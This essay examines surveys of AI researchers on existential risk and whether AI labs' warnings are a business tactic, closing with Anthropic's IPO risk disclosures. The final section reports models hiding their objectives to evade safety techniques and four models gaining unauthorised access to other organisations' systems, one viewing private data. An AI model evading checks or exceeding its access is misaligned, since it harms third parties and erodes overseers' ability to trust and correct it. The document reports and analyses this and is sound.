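No lab is known to have polled a random sample of its own staff, but several teams have surveyed AI researchers more widely. In one survey, more than half of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In another, only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. Both results can be accurate, because researchers estimated a probability in the first survey and named their top concern in the second.

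The first result comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran for the research group AI Impacts in October 2023 and published in a journal two years later. The second comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), a survey that O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran in the summer of 2024. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) questioned far fewer people but also tested how well they knew the arguments for worrying.

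| Survey | Who received it | Answers analysed | Response rate | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | Median chance of extinction or similar: 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers on a large preprint site | 4,260 | 7.6% started it; about 4% are in the analysis | 3% named existential risk as their main worry |
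| Field | Mostly authors at one leading conference, plus students, contacts and safety researchers | 111 | 10% | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

The two large surveys predate the Hugging Face hack and the rapid automation of AI research in 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon".

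### A 5% chance of something like extinction

Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published at the six venues in 2022. They offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work and mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation, so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply.

Every participant answered one question about the long run. They had to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% between five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

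| What people gave the probability of | Answers | Median | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. These answers are consistent with the risk argument.

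The researchers' answers don't quite fit together. Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the median for loss of control was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. A small difference in answers produced this doubling because people tend to choose round numbers. 47% of researchers answered 10% or more to the broader question and 51% did to the narrower one, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. That four-point gap could be chance. Even so, the narrower question should have produced lower answers. Perhaps mentioning a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

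Wording had a much larger effect in another experiment, by Ezra Karger and others, which Grace and colleagues cite. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was put. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and who answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a good reply to the suggestion that people meant a tiny number and typed a larger one, but it is less convincing if they had no number in mind before they filled in the form.

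It is also unclear how many respondents were thinking of extinction. The questions combined it with permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledges that some people described other disasters in their written comments. Reporting that researchers see a 5% chance of AI killing everyone would therefore overstate the results. Extinction and permanent disempowerment both count as existential risks, so the answers are still relevant to premise 3 (a failure could be catastrophic and irreversible).

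### Objections to the AI Impacts survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported complaints from researchers who had been invited to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some of them required respondents to assume machines would surpass humans at everything, which not all researchers expect. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

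Dietterich's objection is right about the long-run question. Someone who sees a 20% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance of disaster if they do, thinks the overall chance of disaster by that route is 1%. But the three direct questions did not ask anyone to assume that the machines will exist, and on all three, a larger share of people answered 10% or more than on the long-run question.

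Some critics also pointed to the survey's funding, because AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against expecting human extinction. A funder's interest is a good reason to check the survey's wording and sampling, both of which AI Impacts has made public.

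The larger problem is that 85% of the people invited did not respond. AI Impacts compared public information about samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so the survey is less informative about companies than about universities. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. But people in industry and senior researchers gave similar answers to others about extremely bad outcomes.

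A bias towards people who already worried about AI would matter more. To test for it, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median answer to the extinction questions was also 5%, so an excess of already worried respondents can't explain the result.

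The same check shows how little the 5% figure can be relied on, because people also answer 5% when they have barely considered the matter. The survey is good evidence that most AI researchers in 2023 were unwilling to rule out a catastrophe, but weak evidence of how likely one is.

Researchers' estimates of the risk from AI fell between 2022 and 2023, even though they had come to expect human-level machines more than a decade sooner. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the average estimate fell from 14% to 9%.

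### Alignment as important, hard and no more urgent than other work

Grace and colleagues also summarised Stuart Russell's argument that a very advanced AI may carry out a request literally and miss what people wanted. This is close to premise 2 (nothing guarantees that AI will do what its makers intend). Of the respondents who read the summary, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

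That combination resembles the objection that safety work is premature. A researcher could agree with Russell about the problem and with LeCun about the timing. She could also think alignment is so hard that a year of work on it would achieve less than a year on something else.

Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. The two answers are compatible because respondents could think safety research deserved more attention than it was getting without thinking Russell's problem was the best one in AI to work on.

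The safety research that the 70% supported also covers more than loss of control. The examples given to respondents included making algorithms easier to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, and finding policies that spread AI's benefits. Half of the respondents saw a list that also included research on bias, but the addition made no measurable difference to their answers. Some of the support must have come from people who don't fear losing control of AI.

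Other answers show how far these researchers were from a shared sense of alarm:

- They rated 11 traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043. The only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not was taking actions to gain power, which is the behaviour that worries Carlsmith most.
- When asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower than the current speed and 39% chose faster.
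- Some 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

Smaller surveys that Grace and colleagues review also found a large, worried minority. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2%. The numbers vary with who is asked and how the question is worded, but none of these surveys found that researchers as a whole were confident of safety or resigned to disaster.

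### The 3% who named existential risk

The UCL team thought that asking researchers for probabilities treated them as prophets and hid the variety of their concerns, so their survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It received 3,718 answers.

The team tried to sort the answers with software, found the results unhelpful, and read them all instead. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and put each answer into up to three. Ananya Karanam did most of this work and described it in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, acknowledging that "subjective judgment shaped the codes and categories".

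The most common worries were malicious use of AI (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, at 3.4%, came behind bias, privacy and hype. But several of the smaller categories overlap with it:

| Category | Share of answers | An example of what people wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | People use AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing if it is aligned with their interests |
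| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI takes over and humans go extinct |
| Safety | 1.6% | AGI is approaching but we are not ready |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | AI's growing abilities eventually disempower humans |

The example under "disempowerment" describes an existential risk as specialists in the subject define it. Together the four categories come to 10%, or somewhat less if some answers fall into more than one. That would make fear of uncontrolled AI about as common as fear of malicious use, the largest single category. But combining related categories would enlarge the other worries too. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned people misusing, overusing or uncritically trusting AI. However the categories are grouped, the great majority of answers named something other than loss of control.

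O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. Responses to their own closed questions cast doubt on this, since about 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The question gave no date or definition, so the result doesn't show that researchers expected AGI soon, but it suggests that the field hasn't dismissed the idea.

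Only 5% of people who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. So even researchers who accept something like premise 1 (that AI may become far more capable than people) mostly worry about other things.

In other closed questions, 87% of the researchers said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or were in balance with them, and 9% said the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. From a list of possible harms, both the researchers and the public most often picked disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

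However, four in ten of the researchers said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said that it should (Tech Brew, 2025). The team's full report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), adds that researchers considered it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

UCL's sample is larger than AI Impacts' but probably less representative. The team emailed 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 of them. UCL did not pay participants, and AI Impacts criticizes the team for not reporting any attempt to measure how respondents differed from non-respondents. These faults could shift the percentages but are unlikely to raise the 3% figure to a majority.

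### How one person can give both answers

A researcher who works on image recognition might see fake videos of politicians every week and be almost certain that they will distort elections in the next few years. She might also think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction at some point. Without contradicting herself, she could tell AI Impacts that the probability of extinction is 5%, which matches the median answer, and tell UCL that misinformation is the one thing that worries her most.

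Her answer to UCL doesn't show that she thinks misinformation is the more serious problem, because few people worry in proportion to expected deaths. A 5% chance of extinction, with about eight billion people alive, is equivalent to 400 million expected deaths. But people worry about what is likely, close and familiar, or what they might be able to change.

A less flattering explanation is that she entered 5% because the form required a number, and otherwise never thinks about extinction. Neither survey distinguishes between these two researchers, though they would probably behave very differently if offered a job in AI safety.

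The AI Impacts data show both patterns. About half of the respondents rated how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong came seventh when ranked by the share who chose "extreme". So the two surveys appear to conflict mostly because one asked about the chance of a disaster and the other asked about the chief worry, and probably not because they reached different kinds of researcher.

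### Whether unconcerned researchers know the arguments

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study. He defined AGI as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists.

Agreement with his statements was as follows:

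| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

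77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, so at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't involve AGI, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus. Or they may have agreed with the first statement because it is hard to say that an engineer should be unconcerned about catastrophe. In either case, support for the risk argument is lower than 77%.

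Field also asked people how well they knew some terms from AI safety. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, a central step in the risk argument, and about 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. People who knew less about the terms tended to be less worried, and Field suggests that skepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity with research than disagreement with its premises".

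Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was weak (−0.23), so knowledge of the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in agreement.

Selection could explain much of it, because people who fear AI have a reason to read about AI safety, and some make it their profession. The safety researchers in the sample knew the terms from their work and were far more worried than the other participants. Only about 25 participants were familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), so even a few safety researchers could noticeably change that group's results. In that group, 15%, or roughly four people, agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

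Suppose that all of the roughly ten safety researchers knew the term and none of them agreed, which fits their average answer of 1.29 on a scale where 1 means "strongly disagree". Then about 4 of the other 15 participants who knew the term agreed, or 27%. The gap with the less familiar participants would shrink from 26 percentage points to 14, and with numbers this small, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

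Field also ran a better test of ignorance, which was to give people the arguments and see if they changed their minds. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages: Russell's summary of the alignment problem, a warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of near-term AI by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and no passage clearly worked better than the others.

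This is weak evidence against the view that skeptics just haven't heard the argument. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each passage, and five minutes with an extract teaches people little about AI safety. A trial with several hundred people and a full course would be more informative.

AI Impacts found a similar link in its much larger sample. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI, and 5% among those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about the subject because they are already concerned. Well-informed skeptics such as LeCun, Mitchell and Narayanan have also debated the argument for years and still reject much of it, which would be surprising if ignorance were the main source of doubt.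 Ignorance may explain why some researchers never consider the risk, but these surveys don't show that it explains why others consider it and disagree.

### Forecasters and expert panels

AI researchers know the technology, but they have no special skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has tried to fill this gap by also asking superforecasters, people with unusually good records on questions about politics, economics and other events. In a 2022 tournament, as Grace and colleagues report, the median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was:

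- 0.38% among 88 superforecasters
- 3% among AI experts
- 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk generally

These figures cover only extinction, so one would expect them to be lower than AI Impacts' 5%, which includes permanent disempowerment. AI experts put the risk about eight times higher than superforecasters did, so which group a reader trusts matters more than how the question was worded. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within a few years. That record may not carry over to something that has never happened, and the experts have no record on it either.

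News reports can hide this disagreement by quoting only one group. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate as "near 3 per cent", which is the AI experts' figure, not the superforecasters'. The article is mainly about a different study, a Delphi study from late 2025 in which experts rated risks anonymously, saw how others had reasoned, and revised their answers over three rounds. This method lets experts learn arguments they had missed, but it can't correct for who joined the panel, which here included two employees of an Australian bank.

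The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked panelists for the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any cause and then directly from AI. This wording is clearer than "extremely bad" and separates AI from other dangers. But it leaves out a future in which people survive and permanently lose control, which is the outcome that Marcus's argument against extinction does not rule out.

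The panel's other advantage is that its members can answer the same question more than once. This makes it easier to see whether they have changed their minds, which is hard to do with surveys that recruit new people each time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the eighth round, in 2026, repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040.

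However, even good forecasters' answers can mislead if the question is badly described. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the panel after readers noticed that one question involved predicting other people's judgements rather than estimating how likely something is. A person might be sure that 30% of a panel will someday describe AI progress as rapid without thinking that rapid progress has a 30% chance of happening.

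### Safety specialists compared with other researchers

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, before a private meeting, the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication of their answers, the median was 25% and the average 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in AI Impacts' survey of ordinary researchers.

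The surveys differ partly because more than two years of rapid progress separate them, and partly because of their wording. One attendee put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Selection is probably the largest cause. People seldom devote a career to preventing a disaster if they consider the risk negligible, and the organisers invited people from this field. The 25% therefore describes the opinion of a small community and should not be cited as the opinion of "AI experts".

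Even this group, despite its high estimates, did not on average want more resources put into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. When asked whether people working on existential risk should put more into it, attendees gave an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, and those who expected it later leaned towards fewer. Attendees were much keener on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on that.

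## Whether warnings of danger are a business tactic

Many critics discount everything the labs' leaders and staff have said about danger, because they think warnings are good for business. Andrew Ng, who compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, made this charge in October 2023. According to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can use and modify, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction".

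In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means bending an industry's rules to suit companies already in it. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Fortune (2026) reported that he repeated the capture charge in August 2026.

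Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, called the companies' warnings "doom trolling" in a New York Times article in June 2026. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport argues that if the companies believe their products could wreck the economy or kill everyone, they should stop building them and try to stop everybody else. If they don't believe it, he argues, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. The New York Times article suggested several motives for the second case, which West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) quotes at length.

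Between them, these critics make four claims that one can compare with the record:

| Claim | Who makes it | What one would expect if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings make products look powerful | Ng, Newport | Companies dwell on what their models can do and keep quiet about their faults |
| Warnings attract investors | Ng, Newport | Companies warn more when they need money, and investors reward them |
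| Warnings attract talented staff | Newport | Engineers who worry about AI prefer companies that warn |
| Warnings bring regulation that shuts out smaller rivals | Ng, Sacks | Companies ask for rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves |

### Advertising a dangerous product

Newport imagines Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. No carmaker would say this, because it would lose customers. The comparison is a problem for the claim that warnings are advertising, since it is unclear why a message that would hurt Ford should help Anthropic.

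In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch, Ng wrote that if a technology is powerful enough to destroy the world, "it has to be worth a lot!" A model that can break into a bank must be good at programming, so the danger is also evidence of ability, unlike the danger of a truck that catches fire.

A business motive explains warnings about AI's power, but not admissions that a model may not do what its owner wants. Pachocki has written that OpenAI's main check for misalignment is getting weaker, and Hubinger has written that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Neither statement would reassure a business about to give an AI agent access to its accounts.

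Ng also wrote that warnings let a company "play savior" by presenting its own products as the safe ones. This fits Anthropic better. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company courts business customers by emphasising safety. But a company that sells itself as the safe choice has much more reason to talk about its rivals' failures than its own.

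Newport's best example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at hacking. In PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he said that Anthropic had told the White House and reporters how dangerous the model was, then released it weeks later with "minor standard guardrails". He did not think the model was a revolutionary advance, but he agreed that AI models' ability to find and exploit software flaws is "a serious concern", so the warning had a basis even if Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

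The Next Web reports that in June the White House used its national security powers to force two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. Newport thinks the company got what it had asked for. The episode shows that warning the government can cost a company sales, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic intended the warning as advertising, because a tactic can backfire.

### Raising money

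In the two years after ChatGPT appeared, Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the danger. This suggests that a company could attract investors without warning of danger itself. Nvidia is imperfect evidence, though, because it sells chips to the labs, and their warnings may have made its chips look more valuable too.

Newport told PBS that the labs changed their message around the time Anthropic and OpenAI began talking to bankers about selling shares. Altman said he had been wrong about AI taking jobs, and Amodei said he had meant that AI would automate parts of jobs. Newport said the companies then "leaned hard" into recursive self-improvement and superintelligence. Neither the idea that fear attracts investors nor the idea that it puts them off easily explains why the labs softened one warning and pressed the other.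 Investors may dislike talk of unemployment and like talk of superintelligence, but Newport offers no evidence of this. He doubts that the pattern is "some grand game of 4D chess" and calls it "pretty erratic".

In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The timing also looks suspicious at first, though this was a strange way to attract investors who were paying for fast growth. But Anthropic wanted a slowdown only if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it, so the suggestion didn't require it to give up any growth at the time.

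When Anthropic went public in November, its warnings did not deter investors. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day, as DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports. This doesn't show that the warnings attracted buyers, who may have bought the shares for the company's growth and ignored the warnings. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treated rogue AI as an operational risk that could bring legal liability and tighter regulation, which is a reason to pay less for the shares.

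A better test would be to compare how Anthropic's shares and those of other AI companies move on days when Anthropic's executives issue a new warning. This test was not possible before 19 November 2026.

### Recruiting engineers

Newport argues that many top engineers in San Francisco already see AI as a sign of the end times, so a company that talks this way may find it easier to hire them. He is probably right. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic for its safety reputation.

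However, these engineers are drawn to warnings only because they are already worried. The better warnings work as a recruiting tool, the more of the staff must be sincerely worried. This is dangerous for a leader who doesn't believe the warnings, because sincere employees may notice and say so. Coxon, for example, gave up unvested shares to criticise the company in public, and three colleagues backed him.

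### Newport on the September statements

Newport was appalled by those colleagues' statements but did not call them marketing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that the labs were acting "outside market interest" and guessed that they were pursuing a "Silicon Valley technological salvation ideology". He had already ranked Silicon Valley's culture above money, recruitment and regulation as an explanation in his PBS interview in June, so this was not a complete reversal.

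He argued that people should be nervous about one kind of AI agent, which runs on a model without its usual guardrails, has hacking tools and few limits on its actions, and can work unsupervised for days. Such agents carried out the summer's hacking attacks. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI could stop working on these agents with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue".

That may underestimate the cost. Customers pay for agents that can work for a long time without help, and the labs give agents hacking tools partly to measure how dangerous a new model is. The Hugging Face hack began in such a test. But if Newport is right that the riskiest work brings in little money, the profit motive can't explain why the labs do it. He describes the leaders as sincere, which he finds at least as alarming as cynicism.

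### Shutting out rivals

Regulation can help a large company by costing its smaller rivals proportionally more. If a safety law cost every developer $5 million a year, a lab that spends $5 billion a year would use 0.1% of its budget to comply, while a start-up with a budget of $10 million would use half.

Ng is mainly concerned about open source. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), he argued that exaggerated risks help legislators justify rules that hamper it. Open-source developers would have particular trouble with a law that held developers responsible for misuse, because they can't monitor or cut off people who have downloaded their models. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor and cut off users of their best models because they run those models on servers they control.

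The regulatory capture claim describes a real incentive, but it is less successful at predicting what companies ask for. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. A company could consistently fight a strict law while using fear to get a lenient one. But it would then be using the warnings to avoid regulation, whereas Sacks complained that Anthropic had caused too much of it.

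Anthropic's proposals are a closer test of that complaint. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating advanced AI with a threshold of more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. A rule with that threshold would exempt ordinary start-ups, but it could still cover big companies that publish their models, and start-ups that build on those models would suffer if the companies stopped publishing. Anthropic adds that it may later make sense to set thresholds by what models can do, since dangerous models may become cheaper to train. That change would be reasonable if the danger is real, but it could also bring smaller rivals under the rules.

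Ng's letters contain evidence that fear of extinction was a poor lobbying tool for years. In 2023 he found that the subject tended to make senior US officials roll their eyes. In the spring of 2026, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he described a British study of messages meant to alarm people about AI. The claim that AI will cause extinction largely failed, while warnings about warfare and the environment worked better. A lobbyist who cared only about results would have changed the subject, but the labs' leaders kept talking about losing control of AI.

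By September 2026 the warnings were having more effect, though perhaps not the effect a cynical lab would have wanted. Senator Ted Cruz, who had earlier promoted a version of the claim that the warnings were a business tactic, called the risk "scary as hell", and Lichtenberg reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. A pause would hurt the biggest labs the most, unless it also stopped their rivals from catching up.

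The claim that the warnings are publicity is also in tension with the claim that they are a bid for regulation that would hurt rivals. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that Amodei's policy proposals are too timid for the danger he describes, which makes it easy to dismiss his warnings as hype. A company trying to crush its rivals with regulation would presumably ask for a lot of it. Amodei's September call for limits on the pace of development was bolder, but those limits would apply to Anthropic as well.

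Nearly everyone in this argument has a financial interest, so having one is not enough reason to dismiss what a person says. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Ng's AI Fund backs start-ups. Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys" after Sacks attacked it, is a partner at a firm that has invested in the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called Sacks's charge a "convenient line" for people who want AI to advance faster.

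### Lovely's case against a conspiracy

Garrison Lovely makes the best-known case against the charge that warnings of danger are a business tactic in his late 2024 Obsolete essay, *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* He argues that if talk of extinction served Big Tech's interests, its richest executives should be the keenest to spread it. At the time, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but Elon Musk was the only Big Tech leader who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Apple's Tim Cook, asked about extinction in a television interview, called for regulation and avoided the question. Amazon's Andy Jassy told shareholders that AI's benefits would be astonishing and did not mention extinction.

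One of Lovely's examples suggests why they were so quiet. When Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner to talk him out of his fears, Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would conclude that companies like Facebook could "do the world harm". He evidently expected warnings to bring unwelcome regulation.

Lovely also points out that Altman was warning about superhuman AI before OpenAI existed, and became more cheerful as the company grew. Amodei published a long, hopeful essay in October 2024, partly to shed his reputation as a "doomer". Both examples count against Ng's suggestion that attention and praise push people to make ever more extreme warnings. An employee at a leading lab, who had discussed the founders' fear privately with "basically everyone relevant", told Lovely that it was "usually" genuine.

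Lovely's argument defeats the idea that the whole industry invented the danger, but it is weaker against critics who accuse only two or three labs. One of Lovely's readers pointed out that companies in different positions can profit from different messages, citing research that found groups tied to Microsoft lobbying in two directions. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub defended open source, while Microsoft's partner OpenAI argued against opening up the most powerful models. Similarly, Apple's silence about extinction and OpenAI's warnings about it can each serve the company's own interests.

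The softer tone companies have taken as they grew is also ambiguous evidence. Lovely thinks the labs no longer need warnings of danger to attract investors and engineers, if they ever did. A cynic could agree and add that Altman stopped talking about extinction once it had served its purpose. His renewed warnings in 2026, when OpenAI was already rich and famous, are harder to explain that way. The anonymous employee's account is weak evidence, because insiders have reasons to think well of their colleagues.

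The essay's count of silent executives is also out of date. Since 2024, senior people at Microsoft and Meta have warned about losing control of AI. Their warnings weaken Lovely's contrast between the labs and Big Tech, but they don't support the conspiracy account, because they followed rapid progress and real hacking incidents.

### Sincere messages that sell

A founder can believe a warning about AI and also benefit from giving it. Imagine twenty founders who all fear AI. Ten say so in public, and ten keep quiet because they think it would sound odd. If speaking out helps attract money and staff, more of the first ten companies will survive than of the second ten. Warnings will be more common among the founders of the surviving companies than among the original twenty, even though nobody lied.

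The same thing can happen inside one company. Its leaders may sincerely hold many opinions about AI. Its communications staff will learn which ones appeal to customers, recruits and officials, and the company will repeat only those. Amodei's belief in the danger in 2016 is therefore weak evidence of why Anthropic published a particular report in 2026.

The charges of insincerity and self-interest need different evidence. Private statements and warnings from before a company existed are evidence about sincerity. Testing whether a message persists because it is profitable requires looking at what happens when it stops being profitable. Newport's account of the labs' warnings about jobs would help with that test if he could show that the bankers contributed to the change.

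People often find reasons to continue work they think is dangerous, especially if it also makes them rich. Newport's dilemma leaves out this mixed case, because he assumes that anyone who believed the warnings would stop, and that those who continue must therefore be either monstrous or insincere.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had to describe the dangers again, this time under securities rules, when it sold shares to the public. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned in the prospectus it released on 26 October 2026 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share this concern.

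The section on risks runs to 69,800 words. Meta's had 15,600 when it went public, as Mills (2026) found in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Among other things, Anthropic told investors that:

- its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and misaligned models could undermine that work;
- models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure alignment "may decline";
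- four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and one of them had looked at a person's private information;
- the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

In a September draft, Anthropic also admitted that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). This weakens the claim that the company uses safety to make money.

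A chief executive can exaggerate in an interview without breaking any law, but a prospectus must meet stricter standards. According to the law firm Katten, US rules require a company to describe the important factors that make its shares a risky investment, and investors can sue if the description misleads them. Vague warnings give the company little protection, and it can also face legal action for describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. A court allowed a case against the exercise-bike maker Peloton to proceed because the company had warned that it might end up with too much inventory when, investors alleged, it already had. A law that protects many forecasts from lawsuits does not cover statements made in a company's first share sale.

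But these rules also encourage companies to warn too much. Leaving out a danger can lead to a lawsuit, while listing an unlikely one does the company little harm and may help it in court. The sentence about existential risk is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's management thinks a catastrophe is likely.

Anthropic also had little choice about including the warning in its prospectus, because Amodei, its chief executive, had discussed the danger publicly for years. Ervine (2026) foresaw this in February in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, a post on a securities-law blog. Ervine thought it would look strange for AI companies to promise investors a transformed world and leave out the danger that their own leaders talked about. So the prospectus partly repeats Amodei's public warnings and is not independent confirmation of them.

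The specific admissions are better evidence. Investigators can check whether a model broke into another organisation's computers, and Anthropic would have faced legal trouble if it had described the break-ins as merely possible. Anthropic's statement that alignment is becoming harder to measure is also about its own work, and investors could use internal documents to challenge it in court.

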